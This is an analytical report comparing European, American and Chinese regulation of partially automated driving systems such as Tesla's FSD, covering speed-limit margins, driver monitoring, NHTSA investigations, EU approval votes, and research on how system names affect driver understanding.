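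The UNECE rules are more lenient about locking drivers out. Manufacturers must disable the system for the rest of the trip only after prolonged inattention, which must at least cover cases where the car has had to begin more than one emergency stop. A driver could ignore every warning until the car began its first emergency stop, then take over and switch the assistance back on.

### Starting a manoeuvre

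UNECE distinguishes three cases for lane changes and turns. The driver may command the manoeuvre or confirm one that the system proposes, or the system may start one after giving the driver sufficient notice. The 2024 text has detailed requirements for the first two cases but little more than the word "Reserved" under the heading for system-initiated manoeuvres, although it already provides for at least three seconds' notice where possible.

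The car must not start a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver to pay attention. If the camera temporarily loses track of her gaze, the car must not leave its lane. It may propose a manoeuvre only for a good reason, and after she confirms, it must check that the reason still exists and the way is still clear. These checks reduce the risk if she confirms without looking.

Other conditions protect the people around the car. Suppose the car is travelling at 80 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 130, and the system is about to move it into a faster lane that appears empty. UNECE tells the maker to assume that another car is approaching in that lane at 130 km/h, just beyond the range of the rear sensors. The driver of that car must be able to end up at least one second behind by braking at no more than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins. The gap closes by 6 m before she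 brakes and by 32 m while she brakes, and one second at 80 km/h is another 22 m. The sensors must therefore reach back 60 m, or the car must stay in its lane. Better sensors allow the system to do more here, because the risk comes from what the car can't detect.

### A standing instruction to speed

UNECE allows a driver to exceed the speed limit with the assistance on, but only if she chooses to. The car must display the limit it has determined. She may set a higher speed, up to the highest limit in the country, and the car must then show her that she is over the local limit. When she enters a zone with a limit below her setting, the car must reduce its maximum speed to the new limit.

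The maker must not let drivers set a default offset, which would keep the car a chosen amount above whatever the speed limit is. With a 10% offset, a car could enter a village at 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone because of a choice the driver made earlier, on another road. The ban is a clear case of withholding a function the car could perform, since any car that can follow a speed limit could also add 10% to it.

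### Hands off the wheel, and manoeuvres nobody asked for

UNECE soon filled in the reserved paragraphs. According to its summary, the first major revision, the 01 series of amendments, covers system-initiated manoeuvres and allows a system to skip its requests to hold the wheel. No country applying the regulation objected within six months, and the revision became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). Hands-free partial automation on motorways therefore has a regular route to approval. A later proposal would extend the permission to "highway-like" roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules.

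The draft 02 series extends the rules to system-initiated manoeuvres off the motorway and to those made while the system is not prompting the driver to hold the wheel. In return, UNECE would tighten driver monitoring, add requirements for how manufacturers manage safety internally, and make them report serious incidents and regular operating data.

The working party that prepares these rules discussed the draft in January 2026. China's representative asked about the frequent amendments and whether anyone had evidence that the existing version was safe enough, and Norway's representative raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group answered that each revision adds new uses and is not meant to repair safety faults in the previous one. This explained the revisions but didn't provide the evidence the two countries had asked about. The working party's chair added that he expected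 the regulation to improve safety and would welcome data from any delegation.

Norway also had reservations about the substance. It liked the stricter monitoring but thought hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring assistance too close to automated driving. This is a serious objection because Level 2 systems, unlike automated ones, are allowed to leave gaps for the driver to cover. If a Level 2 car steers, turns and changes lanes while the driver's hands are in her lap, her role looks much like that of a driver in a Level 3 car, but the manufacturer doesn't have to meet the Level 3 standard.

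The working party adopted the draft anyway and sent it to UNECE's World Forum for a vote in June 2026. UNECE's record of the proposal lists no later step. If the 02 series followed the same six-month procedure as its predecessor, it would probably not have become binding before the end of the year, even with a favourable vote. The drafting group has agreed to take a break before starting another phase.

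### The exemption for Tesla

Tesla sought approval without waiting for these amendments, and on 10 April 2026 the Dutch authority RDW approved FSD under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law. This article lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. The approval is provisional and at first valid only in the Netherlands. Other EU states may recognise it, and a committee of national experts votes on whether to extend it to the whole Union.

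Ford had used the same article for BlueCruise, and BMW also had approval for hands-off driving with automated lane changes, but RDW notes that both approvals cover only motorways. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), lists where FSD departs from the rules. FSD doesn't require continuous physical input from the driver on any kind of road. When the system can't reliably determine the speed limit, it may adapt its speed to other traffic. And because FSD works as one system trained on driving data, it doesn't fit the parts of the regulation that assume separate functions, such as lane keeping and lane changing. The road-safety group ETSC wrote to RDW that FSD appeared to go beyond even the draft 02 series.

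RDW says that it examined the system for more than 18 months, made over 1,000 test runs of its own and used data from 1.8 million km driven by test cars in Europe with FSD. It also requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

Those 1.8 million km are too few to show by themselves that FSD prevents crashes. At the collision rate that Tesla later gave for manual driving in Europe, its cars would have had about one collision in that distance, so having none would not have been unusual. RDW must have given more weight to how the car behaved in its tests. It attributes the system's safety mainly to driver monitoring, rather than to how well the software drives. In April it said that FSD was safer than other assistance systems because of its "continuous strict monitoring of the driver". By June it claimed only that FSD was at least as safe, and gave the same reason.

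Test cars are also a doubtful guide to how well that monitoring works on customers, who aren't paid to stay alert.

### What other countries objected to

The Dutch regulator, RDW, told Reuters on 13 April that it would seek approval for Tesla's software across the whole EU (*Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software*, 2026). The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles discussed the request on 5 May without voting. According to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026), Nordic officials asked about speeding, winter driving and whether the software's name misled buyers.

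Speed became the main dispute. Drivers could set FSD to exceed the detected limit by up to 50%. Sweden's Transport Administration wrote that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed its ability to break speed limits (TechCentral.ie, *Tesla’s Christmas wish*). Belgian road-safety organisations reported problems in 30 km/h zones (Playtech, *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită*, 2026). In July the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, refused national authorisation, partly because of speed limits and partly because of how the car monitored the driver's attention.

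Traficom reports that Tesla had two reasons for the margin. The software sometimes misreads the limit, so the car might travel too slowly for the road. A car that keeps strictly to the limit can also disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding. The first reason has some merit. If the car misreads a 100 km/h limit as 60, a margin of 50% lets it drive at 90 km/h, while a margin of 10% restricts it to 66. But a driver can easily cover this gap, because she can see that the car is too slow and press the accelerator. The opposite error, where the car drives too fast past a school and a child runs out, is much harder to cover.

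The effect is large at low speeds. The table assumes that the driver or the system starts braking 1.5 seconds after a child appears and slows the car at 8 m/s².

| Speed in a 30 km/h zone | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the point where a car doing 30 km/h would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 0 |
| 33 km/h (10% over) | 19 m | 21 km/h |
| 45 km/h (50% over) | 29 m | 45 km/h |

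At 45 km/h, the car reaches that point before it starts braking. FSD may react in less than 1.5 seconds, which would shorten all three distances, but the faster car would still need the most room.

Traficom also worried about the driver's ability to take over. It regards the driver's monitoring and intervention as the system's main protection against accidents, but when the car makes a mistake, the driver must first put their hands on a wheel that may already be turning. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped wheel that is harder to grip. Another concern was that FSD overtakes on two-way roads with bends and hills, where its cameras may not see far enough. Still, the agency thought FSD often made safer decisions than a human driver and expected the system to reduce accidents caused by human error.

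### From 50% to 10%

On 6 October the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced a deal for Tesla to cap the margin at 10%, and promised to support rapid approval across Europe. RDW approved the change on 3 November. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the margin also returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, and that other speed-related functions are off by default. Germany had also asked for a new name, and FSD is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

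The compromise falls short of what Sweden had demanded, and it still seems to conflict with Regulation 171. The reset stops a driver's chosen margin from carrying over to her next trip, but once she sets it, it applies at every new speed limit for the rest of the trip, as a default offset does. Even 10% makes a difference to a child in a 30 zone, as the table shows. But drivers without any assistance commonly exceed limits by as much, so the cap may well lower the speed of some of them.

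Lautier's *Tesla FSD en France* describes another update, which RDW approved on 16 November. The car now warns drivers earlier if they lose concentration during a manoeuvre, and they must hold the wheel above 130 km/h. The requirement to hold the wheel would matter most on German motorways without a speed limit. Earlier warnings during manoeuvres make sense because that is when a mistake puts the car in someone else's path.

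These changes came largely from governments whose votes Tesla needed. France says Tesla made technical changes at its request, and Traficom, the Finnish agency, had expected that, before an EU vote, Tesla would make further changes to help drivers stay attentive. Tesla Mag's *La Finlande autorise le FSD de Tesla* (2026) reports that Traficom recognised the Dutch approval on 11 November, citing Tesla's changes and the chance for owners to get used to the system before the worst of winter. Traficom still warned that snow or slush on the cameras could limit the system.

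### The European and American versions

RDW stresses that the European and American versions of the software are not comparable one to one. They differ in the following ways.

| | Europe, with the updates approved in November 2026 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | An authority checks each update before release and can refuse it | The maker certifies its own cars, and the regulator checks afterwards |
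| Hands | May be off the wheel up to 130 km/h | May be off the wheel at any speed |
| Speed | At most 10% above the detected limit, and no margin after a restart | Driver chooses among driving styles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max" |
| Attention | Closer monitoring, with earlier warnings during manoeuvres | Less close monitoring |
| New functions | Arrive later | Arrive first |

People who rode in the first European cars with FSD also reported that owners had to pass a safety quiz before the system would switch on. But both versions start manoeuvres themselves and let drivers take their hands off the wheel in town, which are the features that worry critics most. Europe's limits apply more to speed and driver inattention than to what FSD can do.

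The difference in procedure may matter more than any single function. In the United States, a manufacturer can send an update to every car before a regulator has examined it. European drivers wait longer for improvements, including fixes for faults, but their cars are less likely to start behaving differently unexpectedly in familiar situations.

### Do the European limits cost safety?

Tesla claims that FSD can cut the risk of major collisions by a factor of seven when the driver actively supervises it, according to the French car magazine Caradisiac. If that is true, a rule that delays the system or discourages its use leads to more deaths. But the claimed reduction looks too high, because comparisons with manually driven Teslas, adjusted for road type, gave a factor of only about two in North America and three and a half in Europe.

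Even at the lower figures, delaying approval would lead to more collisions. In September, Tesla's roughly 70,000 European users were driving about 1 million km a day with the system, or some 5,200 km a year each. Finland had around 6,500 suitable cars in June and took seven months longer than the Netherlands to allow FSD. At the same rate of use, their owners would have driven about 20 million km with FSD in those seven months. If Tesla's adjusted European rates are right, they would have had about two collisions with FSD on, compared with eight driving the same distance manually. The wait may therefore have led to six more collisions, most of them probably without serious injury. By waiting, Finland got a version with a 10% margin instead of 50%.

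That is an argument against slow approval, but a weaker one against the limits themselves, because the cars behind the European figures already had a monitored driver and software that RDW had approved. Nobody has shown that they would have crashed less without those restrictions. The figures end in August, so they do not show whether the November changes help or hurt. A driver who finds the warnings tiresome may switch the system off and lose any benefit it offers, or she may respond by watching the road.

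ETSC makes the opposite complaint in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*. It argues that no public evidence shows that the system adds a benefit beyond the crash-avoidance equipment EU law already requires, or that it introduces no new risks. ETSC also asks why governments should adopt the system while American authorities are investigating the US version. RDW's comparison with recent Teslas that lack FSD addresses the first point, since those cars have that crash-avoidance equipment, but RDW hasn't published the comparison in full.

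### The vote

EU states can recognise the Dutch approval without repeating the tests, as The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD* explains. Lithuania did so in May, followed by Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia and Finland. On 19 November, Italy became the twelfth country to allow the system, counting the Netherlands.

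Approval for the whole EU has taken longer than Tesla predicted. Elon Musk said the system would be available throughout the EU by the summer of 2026, but the committee met in June without voting, and it scheduled only 25 minutes of further discussion for its October meeting, according to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026). The agenda for the next meeting, on 15 December, includes a possible vote for the first time, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), but the Commission can still postpone the vote.

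A decision needs at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population.

| States voting in favour | Number | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 that already allow the system | 12 | 28.6% |
| With Germany | 13 | 47.1% |
| With Germany and France | 14 | 62.4% |
| Needed | 15 | 65% |

Reports about France conflict because its position changed. After Tabarot's refusal in July, his ministry began road tests in September, and on 18 November it still said it was too early to take a position. Articles from late November so describe France as opposed or undecided. On 4 December, Tabarot announced that France would vote in favour. Tesla Mag's *« La France votera en faveur »* reports that he cited the road tests, technical changes and guarantees from Tesla. Entrevue's *Conduite assistée Tesla* quotes the ministry as saying the same.

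If France, Germany and the 12 other states all vote yes, Tesla still needs one more state with at least 2.6% of the EU population, or about 12 million people. Spain is large enough but Ireland isn't. The 12 votes aren't certain, because a country that recognises the approval at home may vote differently in Brussels, as Finland has pointed out.

If the committee approves the request, the decision should take effect across the EU about three weeks later, and Tesla can then choose when to send out the software. If the committee rejects it, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and the other national approvals would end with it, according to the Danish road authority, as cited by TechCentral.ie. Owners in 12 countries would then lose the system, in the Netherlands after about 14 months of use. That prospect puts some pressure on governments to approve the request.

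The vote will also affect other carmakers. Once the Commission authorises an exemption for new technology, EU law requires it to start adapting the ordinary rules, in this case by proposing amendments to Regulation 171. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every carmaker could use the same permission. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that a committee meeting behind closed doors is therefore making a major policy decision, and that outsiders have no formal chance to question it. The objection is reasonable, since the choice between supervised and automated driving on city streets affects many people who will never own a Tesla.

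Writing the exemption into a general rule will be harder than granting it. RDW assessed one company's product and attributed its safety to strict driver monitoring. For other makers' cars to drive hands-free in town on the same terms, UNECE will have to define how strict that monitoring must be. Its regulation currently allows drivers to look away for five seconds.

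## How do the United States and China handle the problem?

In the United States, a carmaker doesn't need anyone's approval to sell a driver-assistance system. It certifies that its own cars meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA may examine them afterwards. This applies even to cars without a steering wheel or pedals. On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a few of its Cybercabs, which have neither, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, after certifying them itself. NHTSA opened an audit of that certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

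No U.S. federal standard specifies what partial automation must be able to do, so a system can have large gaps without violating one. NHTSA can demand a recall only if the system has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Tesla usually answers that it told drivers to watch the road. The agency therefore has to decide whether a gap can be a defect when the manufacturer told drivers to cover it.

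Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains NHTSA's investigation procedure. Complaints or crash reports prompt a preliminary evaluation. If the evaluation suggests that the problem is real and significant, NHTSA moves on to an engineering analysis, which may end in a recall or a finding of no defect. The agency can also open a recall query to check whether a recall solved the problem. Three sets of inquiries into Tesla show how NHTSA applies this procedure to Level 2 systems.

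| Subject | Opened | Cars | Latest known stage | Suspected defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and driver attention | August 2021 | 2.0 million | Recall in December 2023, recall query from April 2024 | Checks too weak to keep drivers attentive |
| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 3.2 million | Engineering analysis from March 2026 | Car fails to detect that it can't see properly and to warn the driver |
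| FSD and traffic law | October 2025 | 2.9 million | Preliminary evaluation | Unexpected illegal manoeuvres that the driver has little chance to stop |

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA opened its Autopilot inquiry after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles, and closed it with *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which covers 956 crashes. Investigators set aside about half, for reasons such as too little data or another driver being at fault, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car lost traction and left the road, and in 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering support.

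NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible before 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for less than two seconds in eight. A car at 70 mph covers 156 m in five seconds, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking hard can stop in about 108 m. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. The investigators looked only at crashes, so these figures don't measure how often other drivers stepped in successfully.

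NHTSA also found that the drivers crashed despite meeting the criteria Tesla's cars use to check driver engagement, so it is hard to blame the crashes on ignored warnings.

The accidental switch-offs happened when the driver turned the wheel hard enough to make Autopilot stop steering. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed, and the driver might still have thought Autopilot was steering. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, the driver had overridden the steering less than five seconds before the crash.

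NHTSA had also sent questions to twelve other manufacturers. Compared with them, it called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did a lot and was easy to switch on. It concluded that this mismatch led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

NHTSA thus accepted that Autopilot was a Level 2 system and that the driver was responsible, but it still treated the design as defective because drivers would predictably stop watching the road. Canellas and Haga had made much the same argument. But NHTSA did not treat the gap in Autopilot's abilities as the defect. By its reasoning, a car that misses the same fire engines could be acceptable if it monitored its driver better or allowed the system to be used in fewer places.

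Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but recalled about two million cars in December 2023. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the company describes the defect as controls that may not be sufficient to prevent misuse by drivers. The remedy was a software update. According to the copy of the report that NHTSA published, it included:

- more prominent visual alerts
- a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off
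- extra checks on the driver when she switches it on, when she uses it off controlled-access motorways and when she approaches traffic lights or signs
- suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly fail to stay attentive

The update still let drivers use Autosteer off controlled-access motorways, but with more checks on the driver. The NTSB had wanted Tesla to block Autosteer on those roads. Simpler controls make it clearer to the driver whether the car is steering, but they also make Autosteer easier to engage, which NHTSA had listed among the things that made drivers overconfident.

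### Did the recall work?

NHTSA opened a recall query on the day it closed the investigation, and its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons. The agency had identified 20 crashes of the same three kinds after the update, and its first tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same problems but were not part of the recall.

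One of the tests was done with the driver-monitoring camera covered. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes the agency as unable to find any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update under that condition. The update would therefore not have given earlier warnings to a driver whose camera was dirty or taped over.

The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall began work out to between four and five a month. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these kinds, or about 18 a month. The difference could mean the update prevented many crashes, but the 20 were only a first count, some cars received the update later than others, and nobody has published how far people drove with Autopilot in the two periods.

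NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had installed the remedy on 98.8% of the recalled cars by January 2026. It is still unsettled whether the remedy makes drivers more attentive, since NHTSA does not appear to have published a result from its recall query.

### Must the car notice that it can't see?

The second inquiry concerns how FSD handles poor visibility. The system relies on cameras alone, and sun glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance systems in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA is investigating whether that software fails to detect the problem and to warn the driver appropriately, since without a warning she may not know she has to cover the gap.

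NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes identified by March 2026, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the car either did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

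An alert just before impact is of little use. At 108 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 101 m to stop. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in about 3.4 seconds, so the alert has to come at least that long before the car would reach the obstacle. A driver who is watching may see the obstacle without an alert, but not if the glare or fog that blinds the cameras also hides it from her. She may also see an obstacle without knowing that the cameras can't.

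SAE International's definitions do not require a Level 2 system to detect its own limits, but NHTSA is considering whether failing to detect them can still be a defect. Under UNECE's rules, an authority can refuse to approve a car that is not designed to detect its system's limits. NHTSA has no such rule, so it must use evidence from crashes to show that the missing warnings create an unreasonable risk.

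Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The company has also said that a newer way of processing the camera signal eliminates the effect of glare, but in March NHTSA did not know which cars had this processing.

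The agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis that month and expanded it from 2.4 million cars to 3,203,754, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

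Several of NHTSA's questions concern the tradeoff between warning drivers and annoying them. In 2024, Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks what testing supported the change. It also asks how Tesla reduced false braking in poor visibility and whether the car then missed more real hazards. Engineers face the same tradeoff when they set the threshold for braking.

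The agency also asks about Tesla's reliance on the driver. It asks the company to list every hand position and activity permitted while using FSD. It asks for evidence on how quickly drivers react, and for Tesla's assessment of whether customers understand what the system can't do in poor visibility. It also requests everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". If radar would have detected the vehicles that the cameras missed, Tesla's removal of the sensor widened a gap that drivers were left to cover.

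Tesla had until 12 August to reply. No recall appears to have followed by early December 2026, three years after the fatal crash.

### When the car does something illegal

The third inquiry concerns FSD's actions rather than its detection failures. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In most of them, the car ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Some cars stopped at a red light and then set off before it changed. Several incidents occurred at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault, and Tesla has since taken action there.

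NHTSA repeats that a Level 2 driver is responsible for obeying traffic law. It then asks whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", meaning the driver gets no real chance to stop them. UNECE tries to settle this question of controllability before a car goes on sale.

The driver's chance of correcting the system's mistake depends on the manoeuvre. If a car waiting at a traffic light sets off at 2 m/s² and she brakes hard 1.5 seconds later, it stops within about 3 m, probably before it reaches the crossing traffic. If the car instead moves into an oncoming lane when another car is 100 m away and both are doing 60 km/h, they will meet in three seconds. After the same reaction time, she has only 1.5 seconds left to get out of the way. Telling the driver to supervise is therefore reasonable at the traffic light, provided she is watching, but nearly worthless in the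 oncoming lane.

Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the inquiry had grown to 62 complaints by December 2025. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions. Tesla maintains that it has repeatedly told drivers the car cannot drive itself, but many of the drivers involved in accidents said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically. Both statements may be true, because a general warning in the manual does not alert a driver when her car is about to run a light.

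### What Congress has proposed

A recall deals with one maker's product after people have crashed, while a law could set requirements for every Level 2 car in advance. The main federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would not do that, since the version before a House panel in February 2026 covered only Levels 3 to 5. The panel advanced the bill, which would set safety standards for autonomous vehicles, override state laws on them and allow cars without steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

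The consumer group Center for Auto Safety (2026) had told the same subcommittee in January that covering only these levels would write a "Level 2 Loophole" into federal law. It argued that Levels 2 and 3 both need safeguards because both depend on a person who can take over within seconds. The group understated the difference between the levels. A Level 2 driver may have to act without being asked, which strengthens the case for regulating Level 2.

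Many cars still let drivers use motorway systems on other roads, as happened at Delray Beach, and a letter published by Senator Markey's office in April 2024 identifies this as an obvious thing to regulate. A House draft from May 2026 defines partially automated systems, so Congress may yet regulate them. Two narrower measures concern what buyers learn about a car's abilities. A California law already covers how makers market these systems, and the Know Before You Drive Act, described by House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026), would require makers to tell buyers what the automation can actually do.

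### China sets a minimum before sale

China has chosen to regulate Level 2 systems, which partially automate driving, directly. Since the beginning of 2026, 70% of new passenger cars there have had such systems, which the Chinese authorities call combined driver assistance. More than 30% of new cars have navigation-assisted driving, in which the car follows a planned route, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

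A crash in March 2025 had drawn attention to the risks when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier beside motorway roadworks in Anhui province, killing three people. Xiaomi said the car had been travelling at 116 km/h with navigation-assisted driving on. The system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car, and the driver took over about a second later. The car struck the barrier at about 97 km/h, within a few seconds of the warning. A car travelling at 116 km/h needs about 65 m and four seconds to stop, even if it immediately brakes at 8 m/s². On this account, the driver responded quickly but the warning came too late, although she might have seen the roadworks earlier if she was watching the road.

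The following month, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met carmakers and told them to test these systems thoroughly, make their limits clear and stop exaggerating what they could do. In July 2026 it announced a mandatory national standard, GB 47955-2026 (Zhang, 2026, *China issues mandatory safety standard for driver-assistance systems*). The standard takes effect on 1 January 2027.

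The standard divides combined driver assistance into single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-assisted systems, and sets safety requirements for each. It covers what the systems must do, how they communicate with the driver, how makers must ensure safety, and how cars record data. It also requires makers to instruct and train users, though Walter Huang's crash suggests that knowing about a gap is not enough. The April draft covered both passenger cars and goods vehicles, and the ministry gave the public only a week to comment, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026).

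The ministry intends the standard to be used both in approving cars for sale and in investigating crashes. Data recording could help with a problem American investigators face. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant FSD crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Outsiders know even less, as Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the page for the visibility inquiry were fully redacted or were requests for redaction. Mandatory recording would make investigators less dependent on what each maker had chosen to keep, though it would not by itself make crash data public.

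### What each method rewards

The American method gives carmakers a strong reason to add functions. A company can sell a new function immediately, and if NHTSA later finds a defect, the remedy may be a software update that costs little to send. The Autopilot recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its inquiry, and Tesla kept selling cars with the system throughout. The larger financial threat comes from the courts, as in the $243 million verdict against Tesla.

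American makers have less reason to withhold features. NHTSA objects to a mismatch between what a system does and how well it keeps the driver involved, and a maker can correct that by making the system do less or by checking the driver more. Most makers will probably prefer to check the driver more, because that preserves the features customers paid for. The agency will have strong grounds to insist that systems do less only if it finds that better checks don't work, which is why its unfinished recall query matters beyond Autopilot.

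In China, a maker must meet the requirements for its type of system before it can sell the car. If it can't meet those for navigation-assisted driving, it can still sell a simpler multi-lane system, so a function may be kept out of some cars without a crash having to happen first. But once a maker has met the minimum, it gains no benefit under the standard from withholding more functions. A fixed list of requirements can also become outdated as systems change, as happened with UNECE's Regulation 79.

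The two countries also give makers different reasons to choose a level. In the United States, calling a car Level 2 does not protect its maker from a recall, as the Autopilot case showed, but under the SELF DRIVE Act as it stood in February, it would keep a capable car outside the new federal standards. In China, a separate mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. These systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, and authorities will review the maker's safety case and test the system. A Chinese maker that calls its car Level 2 can avoid this standard but must still meet the one for driver assistance.

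## How does reliance on the driver affect what these systems may be called?

A carmaker sells a driver-assistance system by persuading people that it can do a lot. Tesla charges Dutch customers €99 a month for its supervised system, according to Infobae's *Tesla cambió el nombre de su sistema de manejo autónomo en Europa* (2026). In China, it charges 64,000 yuan (about $9,400) for its top package, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Drops the FSD Name in China, Here’s What It’s Called Now* (2026). But buyers can use the system safely only if they believe, every time they drive, that it may fail at any moment, and they see the name and advertising long before they open the manual.

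A car that steers through a city and a car that only keeps its lane on a motorway are both Level 2, so the official levels don't help makers advertise the difference. Some companies therefore advertise "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", labels that aren't in SAE International's scheme and that people use loosely. One plus often means hands-off driving on motorways, and two usually mean that the car also follows a route through city streets.

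The driver of a "2++" car has to watch the road all the time, as in any other Level 2 car, because the number indicates who is responsible and the pluses describe only what the car can do. But a buyer could reasonably take "2++" to mean "nearly 3" and expect to watch the road nearly as little as a Level 3 driver.

A carmaker has good reasons to sell a system as "Level 2++" rather than Level 3. Level 3 would require it to meet a higher technical standard and probably bear more of the liability. With "Level 2++", it can charge for much of the convenience while the customer does the supervising. A company whose system can drive across a city needs some way to say so, but it could list the functions instead of inventing a level.

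### What people infer from a name

In 2018 the American motoring organisation AAA asked drivers about systems "with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist". AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018) reports that 40% expected such systems to be able to drive the car by themselves. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion* gives the sample size as 1,003 drivers. In a later AAA survey, described in AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the figure was 22%, but its question added the words "without any supervision", so the drop doesn't prove that people had become better informed. Nearly one in ten drivers in the later survey thought they could already buy a car that would drive while they slept.

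*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) compared five names. In 2018, interviewers telephoned 2,005 American drivers and asked each about two of the names, chosen at random, so about 800 people were asked about each name. The interviewers didn't mention makes or explain the systems. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be all right with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the others.

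The figure for Cadillac's "Super Cruise" was 27%, according to InsideEVs' *IIHS*. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so people underestimated it while overestimating another system.

A 15-point gap between groups of 800 is far too large to be due to chance. But "Autopilot" was already famous in 2018, and many people would have known it was Tesla's without being told. Their answers may reflect years of news about Tesla as much as the word itself. If so, a new name would remove only part of the gap.

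Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, avoided this problem by inventing names. They had 90 people who had never driven a partially automated car drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise for about 31 miles on a motorway. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised what the system could do, and half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same basic safety information. The figures for eating and phone use in this table come from Global Fleet Management.

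| | "DriveAssist" | "AutonoDrive" |
|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, share of time | 77% | 88% |
| Feet away from the pedals, share of time | 54% | 70% |
| Knew after the drive that the system doesn't respond to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Would feel more comfortable eating with the system on | 27% | 65% |
| Would feel more comfortable using a handheld phone | 13% | 45% |
| Took more than 5 seconds to take the wheel when the system handed over unexpectedly | 6% | 23% |

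Super Cruise permits hands-off driving, so the first row measures confidence rather than misuse. The last row is the weakest evidence. Singer and Jenness had chosen four seconds as their threshold for a slow response, and the two groups did not differ significantly at that threshold (p = 0.22). The five-second difference rests on roughly ten drivers, but the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a summary of the same experiment, presents it as a key finding.

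The experiment also changed the name and the emphasis together, so it can't separate their effects. A regulator therefore can't tell from it what banning a word would do if the rest of the advertisement stayed the same.

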